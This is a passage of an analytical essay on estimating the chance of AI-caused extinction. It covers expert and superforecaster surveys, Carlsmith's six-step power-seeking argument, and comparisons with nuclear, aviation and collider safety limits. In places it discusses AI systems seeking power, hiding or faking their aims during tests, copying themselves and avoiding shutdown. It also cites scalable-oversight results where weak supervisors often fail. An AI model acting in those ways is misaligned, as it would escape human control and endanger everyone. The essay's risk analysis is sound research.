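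Newer figures of the same kind are hard to find. When AlexChalk (2025) asked for some in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replied in July 2025 that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still gave the 2023 survey's date of 2047 as the result of the most recent large expert survey. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But that is a view about policy, which a person could hold whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

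### The persuasion tournament

People who answer a survey may spend a minute on a question they have never considered. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, was designed to get more careful answers. About half the participants were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range predictions, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers. They made forecasts alone, discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read other teams' arguments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants could earn bonuses for writing persuasive rationales and for predicting what the others would say.

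These are the medians for 2100. A "catastrophe" kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts in the AI rows are AI specialists.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups' median estimates for extinction by AI differ by a factor of eight, but estimates within each group varied far more. Among superforecasters who gave an answer above zero, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest.

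Months of argument changed very little. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think that people look for evidence to confirm what they already believe when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. As evidence, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. The difference between the near and distant forecasts also has a more innocent explanation, because someone who expects superintelligence in 2060 should put very little of the risk before 2030.

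The experts may also not have been typical of experts in general. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Just over half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader suspected that the experts who stayed tended to be open to strange ideas, which would raise their median estimate.

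Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers also scored how well participants predicted one another's answers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the results as support for low estimates. Among superforecasters, the fifth who were best at predicting others' answers put extinction from all causes at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Someone who can predict an opponent's answer has plausibly understood the opponent's argument. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, so a person with ordinary views can predict others' answers well without understanding opposing arguments.

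### Why more argument didn't help

One participant in the tournament blamed its written comment threads and wished for calls where people could examine their assumptions. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an eight-week follow-up that included video calls. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

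Both groups estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to politicians and the public beginning to notice AI after GPT-4 was released.

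Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both also thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next: how long AI would take to go far beyond humans, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

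The two sides' estimates were much closer over a longer period. For the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, to a set of outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The typical concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the typical sceptic expected this in 2450. Much of their disagreement about 2100 is therefore about how soon AI will have such large effects.

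The rest seems to come from general views of how the world works. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the others started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The others also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted as a way of predicting anything.

### Who predicted AI progress better

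By 2025, some of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions, including four on how well AI would do on particular tests.

| Result that AI achieved | Chance from superforecasters | Chance from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
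| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters did so by more. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found the same order. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

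The experts' 3% deserves only a little more trust than the superforecasters' 0.38%. Across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, because the experts did worse on other subjects. They predicted that clean hydrogen would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also expected far too much from machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and the experts were further off. The experts may simply have expected every kind of technology to advance quickly, which turned out to be right for AI.

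People whose short-run predictions were more accurate did not tend to give higher or lower estimates of the chance of extinction, and the correlations were all close to zero.

A good record of predicting AI progress settles only part of the question, because it tests whether someone knows how capable AI will become, not whether they know what aims such systems will have or whether people could stop them. Both sides of the 2023 project already expected very capable AI this century. The speed of progress still matters to anyone whose optimism depends on having centuries to adapt. A sceptic who expected AI to take over the main role in 2450, but has since seen it improve several times faster than expected, has a reason to raise their estimate for 2100.

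Specialists can make better long-range forecasts than generalists, but only on some subjects. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) examined forecasts about world politics that people made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders.

### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

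The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. It announced the panel in November 2025 in *Introducing LEAP*, and later corrected the report. One question had asked panellists to predict how the panel itself would judge AI progress, but the report presented their answers as the probabilities of the different outcomes.

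In May and June 2026, for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel considered an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The overall figures in the table and those from AI models come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
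| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

A catastrophe on this scale could leave more than seven billion people alive, so these aren't estimates of extinction. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts thought such a catastrophe four times as likely as extinction by AI, and superforecasters thought it between five and six times as likely. If similar ratios apply to the panel's experts, their 5% implies about a 1% chance of extinction by 2100. The experts in the 2022 tournament put that chance at 3%, but the institute recruited different people for the panel, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have grown more optimistic.

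The panel has come to expect more from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 panellists again rated, on a ten-point scale, the impact they expected AI to have by 2040. The experts' average was 0.20 points higher than nine months before. The average for superforecasters, who had underestimated AI most in the tournament, was 0.39 points higher. On one measure, superforecasters even expected faster progress than experts. They predicted that AI would manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years before the date experts gave.

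The forecasts from the AI models in the last row deserve some weight, because in July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on the institute's own test of forecasting ability. But that test used ordinary questions, and Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how quickly the skill declines on other kinds. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models learned from much of the same human writing, so their agreement with human experts is weaker evidence than agreement from an independent source would be.

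### The "1 in X" experiment

All these figures depend on people being able to express a vague feeling as a small probability, and one experiment suggests that many can't. Alongside the 2022 tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, they gave median estimates of 2% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause.

In a follow-up with people from the same sample, the institute first listed ten events with known odds, including tails on a fair coin (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). People then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median estimate for extinction by AI was now 1 in 30 million, and for extinction from any cause it was 1 in 15 million.

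The answer for AI had fallen by a factor of 600,000, from 2% to about 1 in 30 million. With 8.2 billion people alive, that lowers the expected number of deaths from 164 million to about 270.

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples. People generally find "1 in 20" more alarming than "5%", according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), so they might choose somewhat lower odds to express the same worry. That could hardly explain a 600,000-fold difference. The examples probably explain much of it, because they showed people how small a probability can be, whereas someone filling in a percentage may never think of writing 0.000003%. A reader of the institute's announcement suggested separating the two effects by showing some people rare events as percentages and others everyday events as odds, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a given number on a die.

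The lower answers are not necessarily accurate. ÓhÉigeartaigh counts five mass extinctions in the past 500 million years, a rate that gives roughly a 1 in 1.3 million chance of another by 2100 from natural causes alone. People might survive one, but an answer of 1 in 15 million for all causes combined still implies that nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI add almost no risk. The public seems to have had no stable number in mind, and each method of asking produced a different one.

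An employee of the institute plausibly expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, since the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But another reader pointed out that an effect could be much smaller than six orders of magnitude and still be large. If the same change of format lowered the experts' answers by a factor of only a thousand, their 3% would become 0.003%. Until someone runs the experiment on experts, this possible effect is one of the best reasons to distrust their figures.

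### Why scores and bets don't work

Forecasters usually improve by finding out when they were wrong. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a plan for using forecasting tournaments on such risks, treats choosing a scoring rule as a separate problem, and this problem is hard when the probabilities are small.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a prize and loses $1,000 times the square of their error. If the event doesn't happen, someone who said 1% loses ten cents and someone who said 0.1% loses a tenth of a cent. Nobody would do a week's research to save ten cents. Raising the stakes helps with most rare events, because the person who said 0.1% loses a lot of money when one does happen. But after extinction, no one is left to pay or be paid. A forecast of 0% earns the most in every future where anyone is paid, so a forecaster who cared only about the money would say 0% whatever they believed.

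Betting can't provide an estimate either, for the same reason. Traders can price a company's bankruptcy, even though it may happen only once, because those who bet correctly get paid. Nobody who bet correctly on human extinction would be alive to collect the money.

One way round this is for the doubter to pay first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. For Yudkowsky this works like a loan that he need not repay if the world ends. Doubling over 13 years amounts to interest of 5.5% a year above inflation. If he could have borrowed elsewhere at 3%, the bet made financial sense only if he put the chance of doom above about 27%:

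1 − 1.03¹³ / 2 ≈ 0.27

If the borrower would otherwise have paid 5.5%, the bet made sense for him at any chance of extinction above zero. So we can infer his probability from the bet only if we know what else he could have done with the money. The stakes were also small enough that both men may have been betting to make a point.

Scoring people on how well they predict each other's forecasts avoids waiting for the outcome, but it rewards knowledge of opinion. The tournament's remaining medium-range questions will give a better test in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

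### Carlsmith's six steps

Another method is to break the scenario into stages and estimate the probability of each one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* to estimate the probability that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each percentage in the table assumes that the earlier stages have happened.

| Step | Chance | Running product |
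|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes and carries out plans | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
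| The problem grows until humanity has lost power altogether | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith therefore put the probability at about 5%, though by 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. His estimate covers existential catastrophe, not just extinction, and excludes misuse of AI by people and anything after 2070.

Small changes to the estimate for each step have a large combined effect. Raising the first five figures by ten percentage points brings the total to 12%, and lowering them by ten brings it to 1.8%. People could reasonably disagree by more than ten points about any of these steps. Reviewers of the report who estimated the same risk gave figures from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 75%, from Soares.

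Yudkowsky objects that this method tends to push answers down, and calls the error the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, which comes to 2%. Trump won. People find it hard to imagine properly that the earlier steps have already happened, and a candidate who has survived five stages is clearly stronger than he looked at the start. If Trump had a 50% chance at the first stage and 80% at each one after that, his overall chance would have been 16%:

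0.5 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.16

People also hesitate to give any step a probability of 99%. But one surprising election doesn't prove that a 2% forecast was wrong. People can also make the opposite mistake and find a story more believable because it is detailed, even though every added detail makes it less likely. Pinker largely suspects stories of doom of persuading people in this way.

Dividing the question into steps is probably more useful for locating disagreements than for producing a reliable total. Most of the sceptics in the 2023 project would accept that something like Carlsmith's first step will happen by 2100. They have doubts about the third to fifth steps, and forecasts of test scores are little help in estimating those.

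### How far averaging helps

When people disagree this much, averaging their forecasts often helps. On the tournament's 38 resolved questions, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. Experts and superforecasters both expected AI to improve too slowly, so any average of their forecasts would also have been wrong.

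A group's estimate also depends on the choice of average. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* compares several for the tournament, including the median, the mean and the geometric mean, which multiplies n forecasts together and takes the nth root. Suppose five people give 0.001%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 12%, the median is 1% and the geometric mean is 0.55%. If the person who said 0.001% says one in a trillion instead, the geometric mean falls to 0.02%, while the mean and median hardly change. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so the comparison leaves zeros out.

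The mean is again the right figure for someone who has to act. Take the final medians from the 2023 project, 20% and 0.12%, and let w be the chance that the concerned group has the right figure. The overall probability is above 1% if

20w + 0.12(1 − w) > 1, so w > 0.044

or about 4.4%. To end up below 1%, a person has to be more than 95% sure that the sceptics are right. Given that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress, it is hard to see what would justify such confidence.

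This argument is limited because anyone could raise the average by announcing a high figure. A group's estimate deserves weight only if the group has given reasons that survive criticism, and the sceptics could say that they spent 80 hours on the other side's reasons and weren't persuaded. They could add that 20% isn't the only alternative to their own figure. Still, the calculation shows how hard it is to justify a very small number when you are really uncertain. The evidence fits a wide range, from perhaps a few tenths of one per cent to some tens of per cent by 2100, and gives little reason to prefer any one figure within it.

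Some of the sceptics didn't think the difference mattered much for policy. One compared a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die with a 25% chance, and wrote that "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'".

### What would change a reasonable estimate

The participants in the 2023 project also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would conclude that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

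That is an average over both possible answers, and a single answer can matter far more. In the institute's example, a sceptic starts at 1% and then learns whether an event with a one-in-five chance has happened. Their estimate could rise to 3.4% if it has, and would fall to 0.4% if it has not.

The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The sceptics would learn most from demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways, or from the development of new lethal technologies. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is closer to the evidence they wanted than any theoretical argument. The concerned group cared more about research on giving AI the right aims. If researchers could show that their methods keep working as models become more capable, and that a model can't fake the right aims during a test, high estimates should fall.

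Almost everyone thinks the speed of AI progress affects the risk. The panel's experts judged catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely if progress is rapid up to 2030 as if it is slow. In their rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at physical as well as mental tasks, so progress in mathematics and programming alone wouldn't qualify. Many also expected warning events to prompt protective measures before a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. How governments and companies respond to the next serious accident will therefore also be evidence about the risk.

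## What chance of disaster is accepted elsewhere

Estimates that range from a few tenths of one per cent to tens of per cent may be precise enough to compare with the safety limits that other industries set for much smaller disasters, even though they are too vague to price an insurance policy.

### Russell's comparison

In late 2025 Stuart Russell told a newspaper that if one chance in ten million a year is acceptable for a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, Whitworth quotes Russell's conclusion that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

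The argument's only premise about values is that extinction is worse than a meltdown. Making the limit ten to a hundred times stricter is modest, since extinction would kill 8.2 billion people, while most estimates of Chernobyl's eventual death toll are in the thousands or tens of thousands.

Russell's figures vary. In *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Koch reports him as saying that people accept a one-in-a-million annual risk of a meltdown and might accept one in 100 million for extinction, about the risk from an asteroid. Koch compares this with the one-in-ten chance that some chief executives acknowledge. That chance is ten million times higher, but the comparison mixes an annual limit with a chance that has no time span.

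A 10% chance over a decade is about 1.05% a year if the risk is the same every year. Compared with Russell's looser limit, that is

0.0105 / 0.00000001 ≈ 1.05 million

times too high, and about 10.5 million times too high by the stricter one. His own "100,000 to a million" fits an annual risk of 0.1%, or about 1% in a decade, so he was either being cautious or using round numbers.

### Nuclear and aviation limits

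Russell's starting figure of one in ten million is a thousand times stricter than the usual standard for meltdowns. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for damage to a reactor's core is once in 10,000 years of operation. The world's reactors have done worse, with five meltdowns (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one every 4,000 reactor-years.

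But one in ten million matches a British target for worse accidents. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects the yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 or more people to be below one in 100,000 at any site, and its goal is one in ten million.

Regulators also limit the risk to each individual. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that the British regulator calls the risk of a nuclear plant killing a given member of the public "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between those levels, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Since extinction would kill everyone, a 1.05% annual risk of extinction is also a 1.05% annual risk of death for each person, which is 105 times the level the regulator calls unacceptable. This comparison doesn't depend on valuing future generations, or on thinking that one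 death is worse when everyone else dies too.

The superforecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a lower median estimate for extinction by AI by 2100, 0.38%, or about one in 20,000 a year. That falls in the middle band of the British rule, so a sceptic could apply the rule and find the risk tolerable, provided that companies did everything practicable to reduce it. The AI experts' figure was 3%, or about one in 2,600 a year, which is above the British limit. Even the superforecasters' figure is nearly 5,000 times Russell's looser limit.

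US aviation rules require that a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" have a chance of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators based this limit on the accident record. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of those, or one in ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an airliner has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, and allowed each one a hundredth of that rate.

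A 10% chance of extinction, spread over every hour of a decade, is about 1.2 in a million per hour. That is 1,200 times the limit for one kind of failure, but only 12 times the total for all hundred kinds combined. The gap looks much smaller in these units because the aviation figures are per hour of flight. Most passengers fly for only a few hours a year, whereas nobody could escape an AI that threatened everyone.

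IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights between 2021 and 2025. At that rate, a person would have to take about 160 flights a day for ten years to have a 10% chance of being on a plane that has a fatal accident.

*Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a LessWrong post, collects limits from other fields. An American standard for bridges implies a failure chance of about one in 320,000 a year. The post also describes the Citicorp tower in New York, which had a one in 16 chance of collapse each year. After its engineer discovered the weakness in 1978, welders strengthened the joints at night. The post criticizes how comfortable many people are with chances of extinction far above the limits that protect individual lives.

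### Extending the British line to 8.2 billion deaths

Some limits become stricter as the number of possible deaths rises. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive called the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people intolerable if it was above one in 5,000 a year. Analysts usually extend this to larger accidents by holding the expected number of deaths constant, so that an accident with twice as many deaths must be half as likely. Fifty deaths in 5,000 years is 0.01 deaths a year. For the death of everyone, the limit would be

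0.01 / 8.2 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹²

or about one in 820 billion a year.

| Limit | Chance per year | How far a 10% risk in a decade exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| US benchmark for core damage, per reactor | 1 in 10,000 | 105 times |
| UK nuclear, one person's death, "unacceptable" | 1 in 10,000 | 105 times |
| UK nuclear, one person's death, "broadly acceptable" | 1 in a million | 10,500 times |
| UK nuclear, goal for accidents killing 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 105,000 times |
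| Russell's looser limit for extinction | 1 in 100 million | 1.05 million times |
| Russell's stricter limit for extinction | 1 in a billion | 10.5 million times |
| UK line for mass deaths, extended to everyone | 1 in 820 billion | 8.6 billion times |

The last row shouldn't carry much weight. The Health and Safety Executive wrote its rule for single industrial sites, and based it on the risk people seemed willing to tolerate from the refineries and gas stores on Canvey Island in the Thames estuary. Extending the rule to extinction multiplies the number of deaths by 164 million. The rule also assumes that an accident leaves a society outside the site that can treat the injured and find out what went wrong.

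The slope of the line was also a choice. Dutch guidelines for chemical sites allowed an accident with 10 deaths once in 100,000 years, but one with 100 deaths only once in 10 million, so the allowed frequency fell a hundredfold for every tenfold rise in deaths. Extended to 8.2 billion deaths, this rule would allow extinction once in about 7 × 10²² years, some 80 billion times stricter than the British line. Both rules are sensible for factories, but we can't use either to set a limit for extinction.

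Nobody could confirm that a technology met such limits. The fossil record shows only that the natural risk of human extinction is below one in 870,000 a year. The extended British limit is almost a million times lower than that, and even Russell's looser limit is more than a hundred times lower.

### Limits for machines we know

One objection is that these limits apply to machines whose failures engineers have counted. An airline regulator can check a forecast against millions of flights, but a p(doom) of 10% is a judgement. The millionfold gap comes from dividing that judgement by an engineering standard, so if the 10% is a thousand times too high, the gap is also a thousand times too large.

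*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces nuclear risk thresholds to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial reactors. Starr thought risk analysis had to account for public values as well as calculations. In a 1969 article, he tried to infer those values from the risks people already tolerated. He found that people accepted about a thousand times as much risk from activities they chose as from ones imposed on them, and that the accepted risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit.

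By that rule, a technology a hundred times as beneficial as nuclear power could carry a million times the risk, which would close Russell's gap. Someone who expects AI to end ageing might well think it that beneficial. But Starr fitted his cube rule to a few rough estimates for things like cars, planes and electricity, none of which could end the species. He also found that people accept less risk when they haven't chosen it, and most people haven't chosen the risk from AI.

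Russell's defenders can reply that engineers estimated the risk of meltdowns long before many had happened. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it. It put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain how to adapt fault trees and similar methods to AI by mapping the steps from a hazard to a harm and estimating the likelihood and severity of each path. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a similar framework because current methods often rely on selective testing and undocumented assumptions.

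This only partly answers the objection. Engineers can measure failure rates for the parts in a reactor's fault tree, for example by testing a thousand valves. Nobody has failure rates for the events that a fault tree for AI would include, such as a model hiding its aims from its developers.

The better reply is that the burden of proof should be on developers, whether or not the 10% is right. A company that couldn't estimate its reactor's chance of a meltdown would not get a licence to run it. In Koch's account, Russell wants AI developers to show that the risk of losing control is below a defined limit before they deploy a system. He also urged governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", according to NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*.

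### The atomic test of 1945

Physicists have more than once had to ask whether their experiments might destroy the world. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the heat might make more of them fuse until the whole atmosphere had burned.

The 1946 report on whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, which Häggström compares to OpenAI's report on GPT-4, contains no probability. In it, Teller and two colleagues compared the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy that the air would lose as radiation. If the losses are always greater, the reaction dies out. They made pessimistic assumptions wherever they lacked measurements, and the losses were still greater, though only by a factor of about 1.6 at the most dangerous temperature. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes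 their conclusion that reaching such temperatures would take bombs that "greatly exceed the bombs now under consideration". Even with such bombs, they expected a further loss of energy to make a chain reaction in air impossible.

Hans Bethe, who had led the bomb project's theoretical division, was equally firm in a 1946 article, republished as Bethe (2020). He wrote that existing bombs could not set off a nuclear explosion in any substance found naturally on Earth.

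The well-known odds of "three in a million" come from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton would go ahead only if the chance of vaporising the world was below three in a million, and the scientists' estimate allegedly met that condition. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives Compton's odds as one in three million, which is nine times lower. Bethe later objected that ignition was impossible, not merely improbable.

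The story is weak evidence of what the scientists accepted. Buck published it 14 years after the test, and nothing in the 1946 report could have produced such a figure. Compton wrote in his 1956 memoir that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind, which suggests a limit of zero. If he used three in a million, he accepted up to about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people, during a war that was killing millions. A 10% chance of extinction is about 33,000 times as high as three in a million.

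Some physicists were uneasy about relying on calculations at all. Before an underwater bomb test in 1946, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman warned that nobody could imagine everything that might happen in such new territory. He thought the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe would look very weak to an outsider. His worry proved unfounded. In 1979 two physicists calculated that igniting the oceans would take a 20-million-megaton bomb and seawater with about twenty times its actual concentration of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

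### Particle colliders

In 1999 people began to ask whether a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York State, could destroy the Earth. The laboratory asked four physicists to review three possible disasters. The collider might make a black hole that swallowed the planet, tip empty space into a different state, or create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that converts everything it touches into more of itself. The reviewers rejected all three on theoretical grounds. They added that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

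Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used astronomical evidence of this kind to show that the chance of a strangelet disaster was below one in 50 million.

In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent criticised the physicists who set such bounds for finding the bound their evidence could support and then judging it reassuring, without first working out what limit would be consistent with safety policy elsewhere. With six billion people alive, a bound of one in 50 million allows up to 120 expected deaths. Few people would approve a physics experiment that was expected to kill 120 bystanders, and the Brookhaven reviewers' most conservative bound allowed 60,000 expected deaths.

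Kent did this himself, using policy on radiation hazards. He concluded that the risk of catastrophe should be no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even without counting future generations. That is ten million times stricter than Russell's looser limit for AI. Kent's numbers were upper bounds, though, so the real risk could have been far lower. The Brookhaven reviewers relied mainly on their theoretical arguments.

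CERN did its own safety review before it started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008. Its safety group calculated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already caused collisions equivalent to about 100,000 of the collider's research programmes. However, anything cosmic rays create might be moving fast enough to fly straight through the planet, while something created in the collider could be slow enough to stay. To assess the risk from black holes, the group therefore also looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop such black holes. Astronomers can see that these stars have survived.

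### When the safety argument may be wrong

In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that a calculated risk is conditional on the calculation being right. The overall probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound argument) × P(sound argument) + P(disaster | flawed argument) × P(flawed argument)

To take invented figures, suppose physicists calculate that the risk of a disaster is one in a billion. Suppose also that one in a thousand arguments of this kind contains a serious flaw, and that if this one does, the chance of disaster is one in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated risk. A more precise calculation would hardly change the total, because nearly all the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

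Good physicists make such mistakes. In 1954 American weapons scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

A safety case is stronger when it rests on independent arguments. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The safety case for the colliders was stronger because it used both theory and astronomy.

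A company that claimed to meet Russell's limit of one in 100 million would have the same difficulty. If the chance of extinction were 1% when its safety argument was flawed, the company could meet the limit only if the chance of a flaw was below one in a million. No existing test of an AI model could justify such confidence. But Ord and his colleagues' point mostly affects very small estimates. It gives no reason to raise a p(doom) of 10%, because if the reasoning behind that figure is flawed, the true risk could be lower.

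### Tegmark's "Compton constant"

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, called on AI companies to follow what he believed was Compton's example and calculate the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence, which he called the "Compton constant". He told the Guardian that it was not enough for companies to say they felt good about it. He thought governments would be more willing to agree on safety rules if several companies reached similar figures.

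Tegmark and three colleagues had tried part of such a calculation in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by having weaker AI models supervise stronger ones in four games. They measured the gap in ability in Elo points, as in chess. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger chess player would expect to score about 91%, the supervisor succeeded in about 52% of debates and less than 14% of the other games. Tegmark put the Compton constant for a race to build AI that surpasses humans at more than 90%.

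Nobody knows how a success rate in a debating game relates to control of a real superintelligence. The 1946 physicists, by contrast, could use measured properties of nuclei and choose the worst plausible value where they had no measurement. The constant also covers only loss of control, so it would be an upper limit on extinction by that route and would leave out extinction caused by people using AI to kill. Publishing the calculation would still be useful, because critics could then see which assumption produced the number.

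### What AI rules and company policies require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must consider four risks in particular: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

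A company must define and justify acceptance criteria for each risk. It must set measurable tiers, based at least partly on what a model can do, and leave a safety margin for errors and for changes in the model. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must hold back or restrict the model until the risk becomes acceptable.

The code doesn't set a maximum probability of extinction or of anything else, so each company chooses its own limit. Companies should settle their criteria before they look at a model's results, which partly answers Kent, but the people running the experiment still decide how much risk is acceptable.

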